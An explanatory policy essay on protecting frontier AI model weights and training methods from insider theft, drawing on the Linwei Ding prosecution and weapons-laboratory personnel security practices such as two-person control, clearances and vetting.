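In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading AI companies at roughly RAND's security level 3. That level should be enough to deal with an ordinary dishonest employee but not one who works for a capable foreign state. Companies don't publish their levels, so the rating is an outsider's estimate. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the task force's draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

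### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The best-documented insider case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a US permanent resident in 2021. According to the indictment described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files covered the chips in Google's AI supercomputers and the software that makes thousands of them work together. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking model weights.

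Around June 2022, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese startup. In 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan, while still working for Google. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he did not tell Google about either company, and an intern used his badge while he was in China to make it look like he was at the office. Less than two weeks before he left Google in December 2023, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

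In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee of seven counts of economic espionage (stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government) and seven of trade secret theft. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reported that the jury deliberated for only three hours.

Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that no rational jury could be sure that Ding knew or intended that copying the files would benefit the Chinese government during the year he was doing it. Ding did not apply to a government-backed talent program until later in 2023.

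Atkins (2026) reported in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* that prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months. The judge thought the standard range of zero to six months was too low for a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." Ding must also pay almost $190,000 in restitution.

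The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (Associated Press, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies: Zhisuan, the startup investor MiraclePlus and three MiraclePlus affiliates. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan.

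In an earlier Google case, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer in the self-driving car program, downloaded thousands of files before he left and later became an executive at Uber. He pleaded guilty to one of 33 charges and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice. His sentence was longer, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Both men took engineering knowledge to use in their next venture. Two cases are too few to show what insiders usually want, and a company that loses weights may prefer not to announce it. Still, these cases are a reason to doubt that guarding the weights alone would be enough.

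The Ding case also shows a legal difference between a company and a weapons laboratory. Turab Lookman, the former Los Alamos scientist, was convicted of a felony for lying to a counterintelligence officer about a Chinese talent program. Ding's silence about his startups broke Google's trust but was not itself a federal crime, so prosecutors had to prove that he stole trade secrets. His lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

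### Weapons codes and weights compared

| | Weapons codes | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 800 megabytes in Wen Ho Lee's case | About a terabyte for a model with a trillion weights of one byte each |
| Legitimate users | About 250 people a year had access to W88 data | Few need the file, but thousands of staff and millions of customers may need its output |
| Use by customers | None | Constant, for models on sale |
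| Useful life | Decades | Probably a few years at most |
| Legal status | Restricted Data, secret from the moment of creation | Private trade secret, sometimes subject to export controls |
| Knowledge in people's heads | Designers remember much that matters | Nobody can memorize weights, but people can remember how to train them |

Model weights are harder to steal over a network than the files Wen Ho Lee copied at Los Alamos because they are much larger. If a security team limits outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second, someone could send out Lee's files in about 13 minutes, while a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days, long enough for someone to notice. But a terabyte also fits on a drive the size of a wallet, and OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos in briefcases, so the limit is useful only if staff can't plug in drives or carry them out.

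A company that sells access to its best model can't keep the only copy of the weights in a vault, because every server that answers customers needs a working copy. The task force's air-gapped network is for developing models and using them inside the company. A rival can also train an imitation on the answers customers receive, and personnel rules won't prevent that.

Weights lose value much faster than weapon designs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), cites research showing that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original computing. A company therefore has much less reason than DOE to impose lifelong duties on former staff, though a few months' lead on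 a model that can design weapons or break into networks could still matter a great deal.

Whether model weights need more protection than researchers depends on the thief. Someone with stolen weights has a working model at once, while someone with a stolen training method needs computers, data and engineers to use it, but can then apply it to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that people can pass on some of the most important methods in a casual conversation. A hostile state with a large AI industry might therefore reasonably prefer a senior researcher to a file. The closest parallel at the weapons laboratories is Klaus Fuchs, who understood implosion and would not have been stopped by an inventory of disks.

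### Testing the laboratory practices

Need-to-know works well for model weights because most employees can do their jobs by sending questions to the model, without access to the weights themselves. The task force's draft requires the company to test and sign all code before it runs inside an enclave, and bans live programming inside it. This would slow down the researchers who study a model's internal workings or adjust its weights directly, but they are a small part of the staff.

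Need-to-know disrupts work much more when it is applied to training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartments the central principle for protecting these methods, but at their two highest levels a company might also have to restrict researchers' travel and conversations. Groves and Oppenheimer quarreled over the same tradeoff, and there is still no good measurement of the lost work. The RAND levels draw on the judgments of 20 experts, who thought that attackers of every kind could easily exploit human weaknesses such as careless talk. Those judgments are useful evidence about where to look for weaknesses, but not about which controls work.

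Two-person control may suit model weights better than it suits most weapons data. Copying a whole model out of its enclave is rare and deliberate, so a second approval adds little work. In the task force's draft, one of the two people must be a level 5 custodian, and the company can split a cryptographic key so that neither can unlock the file alone, which is much stronger protection than having a colleague watch the transfer.

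Requiring two people to approve access to model weights leaves a gap, because servers routinely load the weights without anyone's approval. A dishonest engineer could change the program that loads them, so two people also have to approve changes to that program, and the second has to read the changes rather than just sign off. At Los Alamos in 2004, employees signed for an inventory that nobody had taken. The case for two-person approval rests on experience with weapons and on common sense, since no AI company has published data on thefts that the rule prevented.

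An AI company can monitor user activity on the computers it owns, as DOE does. Ding's uploads went on for almost a year, which suggests that Google either did not detect them or did not act on what it detected. Monitoring should work better if it flags rare events, such as any large transfer out of an enclave, than if it flags unusual behavior among thousands of engineers who move big files every day. Los Alamos's software flagged unusual behavior, and its alert about Lee was one of many.

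AI companies also need to monitor how employees use internal models, which the laboratories did not have in Lee's time. An unreleased model can produce sensitive information that no file contains, so Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends logging employees' prompts and the models' responses. Those logs would reveal a lot about the employees and would also be valuable to a thief.

A company should know every place where it keeps its weights, including the many versions it saves during training, and delete the ones it doesn't need. Los Alamos did the same with most of its classified disks and drives. This is probably the easiest practice to adopt, although it would not have stopped Jessica Quintana, will not reveal a stolen copy, and does not protect knowledge in people's heads.

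AI companies should not adopt the laboratories' polygraph screening. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs, with exceptions for some national security work and for investigations of specific losses. The base-rate problem is as bad at an AI company as at a laboratory. At a company with 300 employees, one of them a spy, the sensitive setting in the National Research Council's example would wrongly flag about 48 people.

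Clearances are the hardest practice to transfer. A DOE investigator can use FBI and intelligence records, while a company can use only records that private employers may lawfully obtain. Only US citizens can hold a clearance, so a company that adopted the citizenship rule would have excluded Ding, but also many honest colleagues.

Vetting at hiring would probably not have caught someone like Ding, whose known misconduct began about three years after he joined Google. A duty to report foreign contacts and second jobs, backed by checks of company records and travel, would have had a better chance of catching him. If he had hidden those contacts or jobs, Google would at least have had a reason to remove him.

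### A company with 3,000 staff

Suppose the government requires an AI company with 3,000 staff to put everyone with access to its weights through a Top Secret-level investigation. The cost depends mostly on how many people have access. The table shows the waiting time in person-years, using the official goal of 75 days and the averages of 146 days for spring 2026 and 220 days for summer 2025. For example, 300 people who each wait 146 days wait a total of 120 person-years.

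| People who can reach the weights | Wait at 75 days | Wait at 146 days | Wait at 220 days | Born or educated abroad, at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 years | 12 years | 18 years | 21 |
| 300 | 62 years | 120 years | 181 years | 210 |
| 3,000 | 616 years | 1,200 years | 1,808 years | 2,100 |

The official averages leave out the slowest tenth of cases, so actual waits would be longer on average. But people can do other work while they wait, and the task force's draft allows provisional access with extra safeguards.

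The 70 percent figure comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which estimated the share of leading US-based AI researchers who were born or educated abroad as of July 2023. Companies don't publish their own figures, according to Just Security, which cites the estimate. It is the best number available, but it overstates how many people would be ineligible because it includes naturalized citizens and Americans who studied abroad. If half of the 210 people in the middle row are US citizens, 105 could not apply, and if only a fifth are, 168 could not. The share born or educated abroad may also be lower among system administrators, who often have the widest access.

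Giving fewer people access helps more than speeding up the investigations. Cutting the wait from 220 days to 75 reduces the total person-days of waiting by two thirds, while cutting the number of people from 300 to 30 reduces it by nine tenths and also leaves fewer people to bribe. A company could probably get to 30 only if its software let researchers run approved experiments without direct access to the weights file, and that software is expensive to build.

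If the company followed the task force's draft, with 300 people at the highest level and everyone else at the lowest, it would rescreen about 277 people a year in the first group and 1,800 in the second. That seems a poor use of a security team's time, because careful checks on the 300 would be worth more than questionnaires from everyone else.

### Lost foreign talent

The strongest objection to strict vetting is that it would drive away the foreign researchers on whom American AI companies depend. A brief episode in 2026 illustrated the risk. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release its Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone and cut off its own foreign employees' access.

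The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after two weeks of negotiation. According to Just Security, officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models altogether. Such a ban would go further than DOE's rules at its open-science laboratories, and researchers who lost access would have good job offers elsewhere, including from China.

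Supporters of vetting reply that only a few people need strict checks. Just Security recommends checking immigration status and restricted-party lists for most staff, reviewing the foreign contacts of those who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests, and most closely scrutinizing the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards. Defense contractors already handle foreign staff this way, and American arms export rules allow some transfers to foreign employees after a check of their ties to certain countries.

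This reply is convincing for most foreign staff but weaker for Chinese citizens, the group that worries officials most. Where export controls apply, the company needs a separate license for each Chinese citizen, and under the arms rules the government refuses by default. Some would have to stay out of tests that try to get weapons information from a model. That would be a real disadvantage, though a much smaller one than exclusion from the company.

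### Outside scrutiny and whistleblowers

Secrecy makes it easier to hide mistakes. If the government moved frontier AI into classified facilities, university researchers and journalists would learn much less about what the models can do, and the weapons laboratories already have too few people who can check each other's work. A company can lock up its weights and still publish its safety tests and bring in outside evaluators under the same access rules, but nothing forces it to. Federal rules forbid officials to classify information to hide wrongdoing or prevent embarrassment, while a company's confidentiality policy may have no such limit.

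Companies can also use vetting against employees who complain. A DOE engineer who loses a clearance can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. At a company that followed the task force's draft, the insider threat team could suspend an engineer's access when "risk indicators" emerged. The draft reproduces government guidance that lists disgruntlement and conflict with colleagues among the precursors of insider crime, and an engineer who argues with her managers about a dangerous model may show both.

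Thiergart and colleagues include lawyers and personnel staff in the insider threat team, which helps, but these lawyers and staff all work for the company. Federal law gives some protection to an employee who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime, but it does not restore her access. An outside arbitrator could review each suspension at the highest levels, and with only 30 or even 300 people involved, this would cost very little.

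### Weak legal authority over private staff

DOE can impose its personnel rules because it owns the laboratories and writes the contracts. It has no such power over a company that builds models with its own money. State law may also hinder voluntary checks. In California, where most of the leading companies have their headquarters, an employer that hires an outside firm for an investigative background report must describe the inquiry to the employee, get written consent and let the employee request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which counters economic espionage, told senators that a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns.

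A June 2026 presidential memorandum offers a way around this by directing the Pentagon, DOE and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." The government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the California procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

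Government vetting would fix the largest weakness in private vetting, the lack of access to intelligence records. But an employee could lose her job because of a recommendation that she can't see or answer, so she would need something like DOE's hearings. The offer also covers only companies that accept it, and the least careful companies may be the least likely to do so.

Classified contracts give the government firmer authority. In December 2025, NNSA asked AI developers for ideas about building models on classified systems, and people who do that work will need clearances. But DOE rules require each clearance to match a specific classified task, so the government couldn't use a contract that puts ten engineers to work at a weapons laboratory to clear the hundreds of others who have access to their company's model weights.
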